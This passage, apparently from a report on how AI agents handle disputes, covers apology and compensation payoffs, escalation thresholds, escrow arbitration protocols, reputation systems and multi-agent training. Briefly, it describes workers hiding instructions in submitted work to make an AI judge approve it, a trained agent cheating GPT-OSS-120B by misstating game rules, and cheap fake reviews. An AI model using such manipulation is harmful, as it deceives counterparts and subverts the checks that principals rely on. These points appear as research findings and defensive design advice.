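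To find out what compensation does, researchers would have to assign it at random. They could take one game, send the same apology with and without a payment, and compare the victim's next moves. They would also need to pair different models, since a game between two copies of Mistral can't show how GPT-5.5 would respond to an apology from Mistral. The payments should also have consequences, because in these games they changed the score that the agents saw, but no later round depended on that score.

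### How much an apology should cost

There are good reasons to expect compensation to work, at least under some conditions. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), who found that people thought apologies were more sincere when the apologiser gave up more to make them. That finding doesn't show whether the apologiser behaves better later.

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) uses evolutionary models to study long-run agreements that players sometimes break by mistake. It reports that agreements can survive frequent mistakes if players apologise and forgive, but only if the player apologising gives up enough for the apology to count as sincere. Otherwise, players can break the agreement, apologise and end up better off.

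The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give an idea of how many points an agent should give up when it apologises. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points, and its victim loses 3. If the victim always accepts an apology and keeps cooperating, an agent that gives up less than 2 points per apology can defect and apologise in every round and still come out ahead. Giving the victim 3 points removes that gain and fully compensates the victim.

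Cheats don't always get caught, which raises the price. If a victim notices a fraction q of defections, the payment c has to satisfy

q × c ≥ 2.

If half of the defections go unnoticed, the payment needs to be at least 4 points, which is more than the victim lost. Asking that much of an honest agent after an accident would be harsh. It is probably better to ask for 3 points and improve the monitoring.

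For honest agents, compensation also does less damage than retaliation. If one agent defects by accident and gives its victim 3 points, the pair loses only 1 point in total, from the accident, because the transfer doesn't change their combined score. With contrite tit-for-tat, the pair loses 2 points because the victim's retaliation does further damage.

All this assumes that the victim responds to a payment by cooperating, and Mistral's victims didn't. The size of the payment may be part of the reason. Under two of the three sets of payoffs in the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, exploitation took 2 penalty points off the wrongdoer's total but added 8 to the victim's, so a payment of 3.5 points would have covered less than half of the loss. The agents also had no shared understanding of what would settle the matter. Two agents that expect to work together for months should agree in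 advance on how to make up for each kind of mistake. Coding agents might make amends with work instead of money. For example, an agent that overwrites a fix could restore it and write a test that would catch the same mistake.

### Making the first concession

Often neither side will apologise, because each thinks the other started it. To address this problem during the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whatever the other side did, and invite the other to do something similar. Each concession had to be easy to verify and too small to leave the side making it defenceless. If the other side reciprocated, the next concession could be larger. If it took advantage, the first side would respond firmly, but no more strongly than necessary, and then try again.

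Alice's agent could do this without giving up anything important. It could tell Bob's agent that it will send its next three changes to the login files for review before saving them, and that it would welcome the same in return. Bob's agent can check this in the file history, and a backup protects the security fix in the meantime. Announcing the plan helps because an agent that expects hostility might otherwise mistake a single friendly act for an accident or a trick.

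The first concession is usually a good bet. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent stuck in mutual defection loses only 1 point by cooperating alone for a round. If its counterpart cooperates from then on, the agent gains 2 points in every later round. With ten rounds left after the attempt, the concession is worth making if it has more than a 5% chance of success. It is certain to work against tit-for-tat, as long as no move goes wrong.

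An exploiter, on the other hand, gets 5 points instead of 1 each time the agent cooperates alone. The agent should therefore decide beforehand how many times it will try this. With three attempts, it would lose only 3 points and give the counterpart time to notice. The agent should also offer only concessions it has the authority to make. It can change how it works, but only its principal can decide to drop a claim for compensation.

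Osgood had nuclear powers in mind, so developers would need to test his proposal on agents before relying on it.

### Apologising, accepting and checking

An agent that finds it has wronged its counterpart should take these steps:

1. Check the record, and apologise only for what it did. An agent that apologises when it was the victim, as Mistral did, could weaken its principal's claim.
2. Describe the act, its effect and the cause, if known.
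3. Repair the damage where it can, and offer compensation within the limit its principal has set.
4. Name one change in its conduct that the counterpart can check.
5. Make sure the change outlasts the present copy of the agent. A promise that exists only in one copy's working memory disappears when that copy shuts down, so the agent should write it into its permanent instructions or set up an automatic check.

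Bob's agent might write: "At 14:10 I saved over your fix to the login check, because I was working from an old copy. I've put the fix back, and your tests pass. The repository now blocks me from saving those files unless my copy is current. Is anything else of yours missing?"

Alice's agent should compare that with the log before it replies. If the account is accurate and the fix is back, it should say that the matter is closed and cooperate in the next dealing. Waiting for more proof would repeat the mistake of Gemini's victims, who defected against an agent that was almost certain to cooperate. Alice's agent can still keep its backup, and if Alice has a claim for lost time, it should say that accepting the apology doesn't settle the claim. If the apology leaves something out, Alice's agent should ask for the missing part. An apology for the wrong thing may mean that the other agent hasn't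 understood what it did.

MJ Rathbun's apology would have failed this check at once, because the attack was still online. If the damage has already been repaired, the agent has to watch what its counterpart does next, and the number of dealings it needs to see depends on how often the kind of exploiter it is worried about defects. Three clean dealings are good evidence against an exploiter that defects 60% of the time. But one that defects 10% of the time has a 73% chance of getting through three dealings without defecting, and that chance only falls below 10% after 22 dealings.

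The counterpart must also have had a chance to gain by defecting in those dealings. If Bob's agent hasn't worked on the login files since it apologised, its clean record there isn't yet evidence that it can be trusted with them.

If Bob's agent repeats the same wrong, Alice's agent should find out whether it made the change it promised. If Bob's agent set up an automatic check and the check failed, Alice's agent should ask for a better one. If it never set one up, Alice's agent should ask for a safeguard that Bob's agent can't switch off instead of accepting another promise.

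## Take the dispute to a human or an arbitrator

Bob's agent may refuse the safeguard or deny that it did anything wrong. More messages probably won't settle the dispute, so Alice's agent needs somebody else to decide. If Alice and Bob work for the same company, they can talk to each other or ask their manager. Reid and colleagues point out that control weakens as agents cross organisational boundaries. A company can overrule any of its own agents, but companies that share a platform have only the rules they agreed on, and the open internet has no central authority. An agent that deals with strangers therefore needs to arrange for an arbitrator before anything goes wrong.

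### When to refer a dispute

A referral takes up somebody's time, so an agent shouldn't refer everything. Suppose that a wrong act would cost 1,000 and a referral costs 20. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p) × 1,000 on average. That is no more than the cost of a referral when

p ≥ 1 − 20/1,000 = 0.98.

If wrongly locking Bob's agent out would cause a loss of 1,000, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 98% sure. In the earlier example, an agent was 57% sure that its counterpart was an exploiter after one unexplained defection and 94% sure after two, and neither figure is high enough. The threshold drops to 20% for a milder response, such as reviewing Bob's changes, if an unnecessary review would cause a loss of only 25.

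The formula assumes that waiting costs nothing and that the human is always right. If the delay costs another 80, a referral costs 100 in total and the threshold falls to 90%. If waiting costs nothing but the human is wrong one time in 100, the threshold is 97%. An agent has to refer any decision it has no authority to make, however sure it is.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises the average loss, if the agent judges its own accuracy correctly. An overconfident agent acts alone too often, and an underconfident one refers disputes too often.

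DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or referred the case to a human. The prompt usually said how accurate a simple statistical rule had been in similar cases. From the results, they estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it refers half of its decisions. The last column below shows when that threshold would be right.

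| Model | Implicit threshold | Right if an error costs this many times as much as a referral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | Never |

When an error costs 50 times as much as a referral, as in the example, GPT-5-mini would act alone far too readily. The last two models would refer most decisions even if their own answers were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

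The models also misjudged their own accuracy, overestimating it in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. These errors nearly cancelled out, so it looked well calibrated on average, estimating 80% when it was right 78% of the time.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to correct two models by telling them that an error cost four times as much as a referral, letting them reason for longer, or doing both. The table shows how often each model then made the right choice between acting and referring.

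| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of a referral. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on film recommendations, which weren't in its training data. But without the accuracy figure, it was right only about 84% of the time, because it made up a figure that was usually too high.

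An agent in a dispute is in that last position, since nobody tells it how likely its accusation is to be correct. A developer could supply a figure from the agent's record. If 40 of its last 50 accusations proved correct, it should start by assuming an 80% chance that a new one is correct. The models in these tasks were also making predictions, not disputing with a counterpart that had harmed them. An agent that has just lost its work may be more confident than they were.

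### How a settlement works

Two agents from different organisations can't rely on a shared manager. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, outline a procedure for one agent that hires another. Suppose that the bicycle repair shop's agent pays a translator's agent $100 to translate a manual. With invented amounts and times, their procedure would work like this:

1. The agents record what counts as a finished translation, how somebody will check it, and who will hear any dispute. The terms protect both sides, so the translator gets some compensation if the shop cancels.
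2. The shop pays the $100 into escrow, where neither side can withdraw it alone. The translator adds a $50 stake, which it can lose. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, holds the money.
3. The translator's agent delivers the work, and the shop's agent has three days to challenge it. If it doesn't, the contract pays the translator and returns the stake.
4. To challenge the work, the shop's agent posts a $50 bond that matches the stake.
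5. Both sides submit evidence, such as the signed terms, the delivered file and their logs.
6. An automatic check settles the dispute if it can. Otherwise, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.
7. The contract carries out the ruling by releasing the money or taking the loser's deposit.

The procedure goes straight from the ruling to the payment. If the agents want a right of appeal, the contract has to hold the money for a few more days, and a second bond would discourage the loser from appealing every time. If someone finds an error after the three days, the translator keeps the money but its reputation suffers, which gives it a reason to fix the error anyway.

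Signed records make better evidence than an agent's later account. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that agents sign records of their prompts, tool use and results. A signature proves who submitted a record, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove the record is true.

If the translator's agent hires a third agent for the diagrams, the shop still has a contract only with the translator. Tomašev and colleagues would make the translator answer to the shop for the whole job and then recover its loss from the third agent. The shop doesn't have to find out which subcontractor made the mistake.

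*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard in which an evaluator has to approve the work before the worker gets its fee, whereas Tomašev and colleagues' procedure treats silence as acceptance. Requiring approval catches failures that a client would miss, but somebody has to evaluate every job. Relying on the client to challenge bad work takes less effort when most work is sound and failures are easy for the client to spot.

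Hua and colleagues also deal with jobs in which the client must hand over money before it can check anything. In their example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. Holding the fee in escrow wouldn't protect the $10. Andy pays an underwriter, a kind of insurer, a premium of $0.20, and the agent puts up $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter pays Andy's loss up to a limit. If Andy declines the insurance or the agent refuses to put up the collateral, the job goes ahead only if Andy signs to accept the whole risk.

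The premium has to match the risk. If each failed job lost the full $10 and the underwriter kept the $1 collateral, the underwriter would break even when about one job in 45 failed. Hua and colleagues leave the pricing to the underwriter and have tested the standard only in simulations.

Neither procedure gives much guidance on whether an agent should start a dispute without asking its principal. The IETF draft *ADRP* (Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, 2026) only lets the agent flag a problem. The flag expires unless the principal confirms it in time, and only the principal can file the dispute and pay the fee. An authorised arbitrator then issues a signed ruling directing the escrow service to release, refund or split the money. This process suits grievances well, because the agent can preserve the evidence immediately without committing its principal to a case. It would be too slow for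 thousands of tiny claims unless the principal could approve them in batches.

### How large a bond should be

A bond discourages weak claims because the challenger loses it if the challenge fails. Suppose that the shop's agent would recover $100 by winning and forfeit $50 by losing. If its chance of winning is p, a challenge is worth making when

100p > 50(1 − p), or p > 50/150 = 1/3.

With an amount A at stake and a bond B, the chance of winning has to exceed B/(A + B).

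| Bond, with $100 at stake | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| $10 | 9% |
| $25 | 20% |
| $50 | 33% |
| $100 | 50% |
| $300 | 75% |

A $10 bond encourages buyers to challenge good work in the hope of a lucky ruling. Raising the bond to $300 stops nearly all of these challenges, but it also deters a cheated buyer who has only a 60% chance of proving they were cheated.

The best bond size depends on how well the judge can tell honest claims from false ones. If honest claims succeed 60% of the time and false ones 20%, any bond between $25 and $150 makes false claims unprofitable while keeping honest ones worthwhile. If a worse judge upholds 40% of honest claims and 30% of false ones, only bonds between about $43 and $67 do both. If the judge decides by coin toss, no bond can deter false claims without also deterring honest ones. A marketplace with too many false claims may therefore benefit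 more from improving its judge than from raising the bond.

Who receives a forfeited deposit also matters. If the shop would recover its own $100 and also receive the translator's $50 deposit, it stands to gain $150 and needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even. This makes it easier for people with good claims to come forward, but it also rewards anyone who can fool the judge.

Deterring honest claims also encourages cheating. Suppose a proper translation costs the translator $60 to produce and a useless one costs nothing. With a $50 stake, cheating pays unless the translator expects at least a 40% chance of being challenged and losing. A bond high enough to stop most buyers from challenging could lower that chance below 40%.

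The bond should also be smaller for smaller claims. A buyer with $5 at stake would need a 91% chance of winning to justify risking a $50 bond. Even a proportionate bond is a barrier to a principal with no money to spare. Tomašev and colleagues similarly worry that costly checks on agents' work could leave poorer users exposed to more failures, and they suggest a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

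### Reputation, mediators and contracts compared

Agents can also set up rules that make wrongs less likely in the first place. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several such arrangements. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played every combination of opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Public Goods Game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game, with instructions to maximise their own points. The arrangements were:

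- Repetition. The same agents kept playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and saw the last three rounds.
- Reputation. Agents changed partners every round and saw what their new partner had done recently. In a fuller version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation. An agent could hand its move to a program that had announced its plan in advance. For example, the program might cooperate for both agents if both used it, and defect for an agent that used it alone.
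- Contracts. Agents agreed on payments that depended on their moves.

With mediators and contracts, every agent proposed one, all of them voted, and each then decided whether to use the winner.

A contract that transfers points between players can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this study, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and its victim 0. If the contract makes a lone defector give its victim 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the victim with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

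The next table gives the models' average gain as a share of what full cooperation would have added. Zero means they did no better than if everyone had defected.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 58.7% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32.1% |
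| Reputation, fuller version | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 22.7% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69.5% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80.1% |

Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Contracts worked best overall, with the largest advantage in the Public Goods Game, where three players have to cooperate at once. In the Trust Game, meeting the same partner again worked better than contracts.

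The averages hide large differences between models:

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 9% | 13% | 14% | −13% | 9% |
| Repetition | 62% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 50% | 54% |
| Reputation | 38% | 28% | 20% | 33% | 34% | 40% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 27% | 15% | 9% | 28% | 26% | 32% |
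| Mediation | 86% | 87% | 85% | 76% | 24% | 58% |
| Contracts | 56% | 106% | 114% | 83% | 45% | 78% |

GPT-4o gained little from mediators because it often declined to use them, sometimes to "stay unpredictable". The Gemini models got more than 100% from contracts because the payments can give one player more than its share. Claude sometimes did worse with contracts than it would have if everyone had defected. In the Public Goods Game, it averaged 0.85 points with contracts, compared with 1 point if everyone had defected. That average varied widely between the three runs, but an agent should still check how much its principal would lose under a contract if the others didn't keep their side of it.

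Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Repetition, mediators and contracts then each achieved at least 99% of the possible gain. The weaker models had mostly disappeared, so the figure applies to capable agents rather than a mix of weak and capable ones.

Reputation worked surprisingly badly, and more information made it worse. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, and they defected against a recent defector 80% to 100% of the time. Reputation is difficult partly because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, everyone else has to judge correctly who was at fault in a dispute between two players. An agent that justly retaliated against a cheat also has a defection on its record. A reputation system could avoid this problem by recording the outcomes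 of disputes instead of defections.

The benchmark leaves out the hardest part of a real dispute, which is deciding what happened, because moves were always visible and every payment went through. In the example contract, a player that defects against a cooperator gains 1 point and risks a fine of 2. The fine deters the player only if it expects to be fined at least half the time, which depends on the judge.

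### Fake reviews and fake identities

Real reputation systems also have to cope with lies. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a protocol that lets agents register an identity and review each other on public blockchains. The study covers every registration and review on three blockchains from the protocol's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
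|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews once the fakes are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The protocol stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can open another account. Reviews rarely come with proof that the reviewer dealt with the agent, and the scores don't use the same scale. An agent that chose its counterparts or arbitrators by these ratings would mostly be trusting whoever had paid a few cents to influence them.

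Accepting reviews only with proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, although two colluding agents could still trade with each other to get that proof. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can also build a good record by taking only easy jobs, and that a client can falsely report failures to damage a competitor. They suggest that agents collect signed credentials for particular skills from issuers with reputations of their own, which would let a reader ignore praise from strangers.

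### Weaknesses of the judge

A party can try to manipulate an AI judge through what it submits. Tomašev and colleagues describe workers that hide instructions in their work to make an AI checker approve it, so a program should remove anything in the evidence that looks like an instruction. Accusations can mislead a judge even without hidden instructions, as they misled Arslan's auditor model, so the judge should see the original records before the parties' arguments.

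Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Three copies of one model may make the same mistakes, which would keep the majority's accuracy close to 80%. A copy may also favour a party that runs on the same model and argues the way it does, so a panel should mix models from different developers. Tomašev and colleagues also describe paying judges for agreeing with the majority, but this can encourage judges to guess what the others will say.

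Some questions, such as whether a translation reads naturally, have no checkable answer. Tomašev and colleagues accept that even precise criteria won't always prevent disputes over them, and recommend dividing a job until somebody can verify each part. The shop and the translator could agree on a glossary of 200 technical terms, which a program can check, and name a human editor to judge the style of three sample pages. An arbitrator that can split the money is also useful, because a mediocre translation deserves some payment.

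Human judges are slow, and they start to approve requests without reading them when they receive too many. If a reviewer needs five minutes per dispute and a company's agents refer 100 disputes an hour, the company needs at least nine reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest saving human attention for uncertain and critical cases. They also warn against including a human who has no real control and is there only to take the blame.

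Agents need to know what to do while they wait for a decision. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, sends any action that breaks the user's policy to a human, who has 30 minutes by default to respond. If the human doesn't respond, the request fails. Doing nothing is a sensible default for a payment, but not when delay is harmful. Two coding agents in a dispute could leave the disputed files alone and work on something else while they wait.

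A human panel can also find a problem that neither agent could have fixed. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a hypothetical dispute over a €340,000 payment that a compliance agent had blocked. A panel of three people has 72 hours to decide, and concludes from the agent's recorded reasoning that it applied its written rule correctly. Punishing the agent would achieve nothing, because the rule needs to change.

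### Services in use and proposals

As of December 2026, most of these designs for disputes between agents are still proposals. The IETF, which develops internet standards, hasn't adopted *ADRP*. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post from Moltbook, a social network for agents, in which an agent proposes an escrow scheme with paid arbitrators for "When Agents Need to Sue Each Other".

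Payments have developed faster than arbitration. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examined Agentverse, a working marketplace for agents. Agentverse had a payment system and a single star rating for each agent, but no arbitration for services that were not delivered.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed mandates and receipts to record what an agent was buying and how it paid, and the parties can produce these as evidence in a dispute. Its stated aim is to help payment networks establish accountability and liability, so it leaves the decision to them. *ADRP* would add an arbitration mandate to the same chain of documents. The records should help with disputes over unauthorised purchases, but they can't show whether a translation was any good.

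The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs a service with an AI judge, though for disputes between people and companies. *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides from its international division, AAA-ICDR, says that the AI Arbitrator is available for two-party construction disputes without a hearing and that the association plans to extend it to other fields. Such cases involve at most $25,000, according to a Law360 article from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The system assesses the claims and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator issues it, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *International Arbitration*.

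The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, also let the parties pause a case for up to 30 days before the award and encourage them to try mediation. Agents could adopt both ideas on a shorter timescale. The service's limits are also instructive, because an experienced arbitration body started with small cases that it can decide on documents alone and kept a person responsible for the result.

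### Who is legally bound

*The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an agent or make it testify. It argues that a smart contract can instead serve as the agreement, the escrow account and the court. In its example, the worker on a computing job submits a mathematical proof that it ran the program correctly, and the contract checks the proof and pays.

That works when a proof can settle the matter and all the money in dispute is in escrow. It fails if a mistake in the translated manual leads the shop to damage a customer's $3,000 bicycle. The contract can return the $100 and take the $50 stake, but it can't collect the rest. The shop would have to claim it from the translator's principal, and if the principal refuses to pay, from an insurer or through a court.

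Courts will then have to decide whether the principal is bound by what its agent agreed to. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the law professor David Hoffman expect courts to apply existing doctrines, which weren't designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. The AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises their paper and says that nobody may be able to explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. The AAA sells arbitration, so it benefits if courts seem inadequate, but the uncertainty is real.

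An arbitration clause doesn't necessarily keep a dispute out of court. A Law360 article reports that recent decisions in the United States and Canada suggest courts may be critical of arbitration clauses in the terms of use of cryptocurrency exchanges. Courts could raise similar objections to a clause that one agent accepted from another in a fraction of a second, particularly if neither principal ever saw it.

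Principals can reduce the risk by agreeing to the clause themselves before their agents start trading. They should name the arbitrator, the governing law and the largest claim the arbitrator can decide, and state in writing what each agent may sign. The agents can attach that document to every deal. If the other side's agent can't produce one, an agent should keep the deal small enough for the escrow to cover the whole loss, or ask its principal before agreeing.

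## Train agents to respond in measure

Developers can describe much of this conduct in an agent's instructions, but its habits come mostly from training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The obvious way to apply this to disputes is to have agents deal with each other and reward each one for its own results.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried this with open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started out earning more points than constant defectors would, but drifted into defection during training. Each learner treated the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. If the other agent's moves don't yet depend on yours, defecting always earns more points, so both agents learn to defect.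 After that, an agent that cooperates alone only loses points.

The same thing happened in Trust-and-Split, a game with conversation. Two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other, and neither knows at first which of them values the coins more. They exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. They do best by telling the truth and letting the agent that values the coins more take them all. Agents trained on their own rewards usually told the truth but then claimed everything.

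Rewarding each agent for the total that both earn solves this problem, but it lets greedy agents exploit the ones trained this way. Two agents trained on the shared total averaged 49.9 points each per round, almost the maximum. When one of them was paired with a greedy agent, it got 17.5 points and the greedy agent got 50.6. A developer who rewards an agent only for being agreeable can expect a similar result.

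### Opponent shaping

One solution is opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account that its counterpart is learning too. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early version known as LOLA.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose Alice's agent cooperates with probability p after Bob's agent has cooperated, and with probability q after it has defected. Each time Bob's agent cooperates, it pays 1 point and gets back 2(p − q) on average in the next round. If p − q is more than one half, Bob's agent will gradually learn to cooperate. An ordinary learner in the place of Alice's agent would miss this, because it assumes that Bob's agent will stay as it is. A LOLA learner does three things at each training step:

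1. It predicts how its counterpart will change in its next learning step, assuming that the counterpart only pursues its own payoff.
2. It works out how that change would affect its own payoff.
3. It adjusts its own behaviour to raise its payoff now and to steer the counterpart's next step in a useful direction.

In symbols, an ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected payoff given its own parameters θ₁ and its counterpart's parameters θ₂. A LOLA learner tries to increase

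V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁, where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₂ is the rate of change as the counterpart's parameters change, and η is the size of the counterpart's learning step.

Constant mutual defection gives −2 points a round, and constant mutual cooperation gives −1. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA learners learned to play tit-for-tat 81% of the time without being programmed to, compared with 21% for ordinary learners.

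LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. LOLA also assumes that its counterpart is an ordinary learner, so two LOLA learners are wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

Shaping another learner isn't necessarily fair. When LOLA met an ordinary learner, both did better than under mutual defection, but LOLA lost 1.28 points a round and the ordinary learner lost 1.54. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models can steer other learners into cooperating in some games and into being exploited in others. Developers therefore have to check which kind of shaping an agent has learned.

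### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper method and proved that earlier kinds of opponent shaping had been doing the same thing implicitly. It relies on a quantity called the advantage, which is how much better a move turned out than the agent's average result from the same position. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so that the push on each move is roughly

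own advantage + β × (sum of own recent advantages) × (counterpart's advantage).

The number β sets the weight of the new term, and older rounds count for less in the sum.

Suppose that when Alice's agent reviews Bob's code, it loses 1 point and Bob's agent gains 2, and that β is 1. If recent dealings have gone well for Alice's agent, with advantages that add up to 2, the push is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and it learns to do the review. If they have gone badly, with advantages that add up to −2, the push is −1 − 2 × 2 = −5, and it learns not to do the review. For an ordinary learner, the push would be −1 in both cases, so it would learn never to review anything.

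Piche and colleagues adapted this to a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. During training, the method needs to know both agents' rewards, but the finished agent sees only what any other player would. These are the results in Trust-and-Split:

| Pairing | First agent's points per round | Second agent's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
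| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The case for Advantage Alignment depends on other agents changing their behavior. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a counterpart earns 37.1 points by always cooperating and 30.0 by being greedy. Against a cooperator, it earns about 50 either way, so it has no reason to cooperate. If the other agents were a mix of cooperators and greedy agents that never changed, a principal would do better with a cooperator than with an Advantage Alignment agent unless more than about 37% of the others were greedy.

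Piche and colleagues tested this by training new agents to get as much as they could out of a fixed counterpart. In the game, a round of rock, paper, scissors decides which player values the coins more. Against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to cheat by claiming that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate.

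The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight Qwen training runs produced greedy agents, and all three runs with the same settings on Olmo 3 7B broke down into malformed text. The trained agents also took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators, as the last row of the table shows. All the games had only two players.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a climate investment simulation that didn't use language models. It attributes part of the method's success to a strong bias towards cooperation early in training, which keeps agents from settling into defection before they have learned to reciprocate. That bias can't fully explain the behavior of the Qwen agents, which learned to defect against defectors.

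### Rewards for moral conduct

A simpler approach is to change what the agent is rewarded for. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trained a language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward counted both players' points. A deontological reward, based on a duty rather than results, penalised the model for defecting against a counterpart that had just cooperated.

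In a dispute, the utilitarian reward trains an agent to cooperate with a cheat forever, because it counts the cheat's gains as much as the principal's losses. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a defector produces 5 points in total, while defecting in return produces 2. The penalty still lets the agent retaliate. If it is 3 points and the agent also keeps its own payoff, defecting against a steady cooperator earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 for cooperating, but defecting against a steady defector still earns 1 point instead of 0.

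Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, is an alternative to reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for a purely selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then trained GPT-4o on them. This method gives the developer direct control over what the agent learns, but somebody first has to work out the right answer to every example, which is much harder for a dispute over a codebase than for a small game.

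### Training for tone

The research above rewards agents for their moves, but an agent in a dispute also has to write messages. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to hold better conversations in Sotopia, a simulated environment where two characters with private goals talk to each other.

It is hard to tell which message made a conversation succeed. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much each message contributed to three things: reaching the speaker's goal, maintaining the relationship and learning something useful. They averaged the three ratings, trained a second model to predict the result from the conversation so far, and used its predictions as the reward.

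On the hardest scenarios, the model scored 7.81 out of 10 for reaching its goals, compared with 7.21 when trained on the goal ratings alone. Training on the relationship ratings alone gave 7.24, so in these conversations, looking after the relationship helped the speaker about as much as pursuing the goal directly. GPT-4o rated the messages after seeing how each conversation ended. When it rated them without knowing what came next, the trained model scored 6.69.

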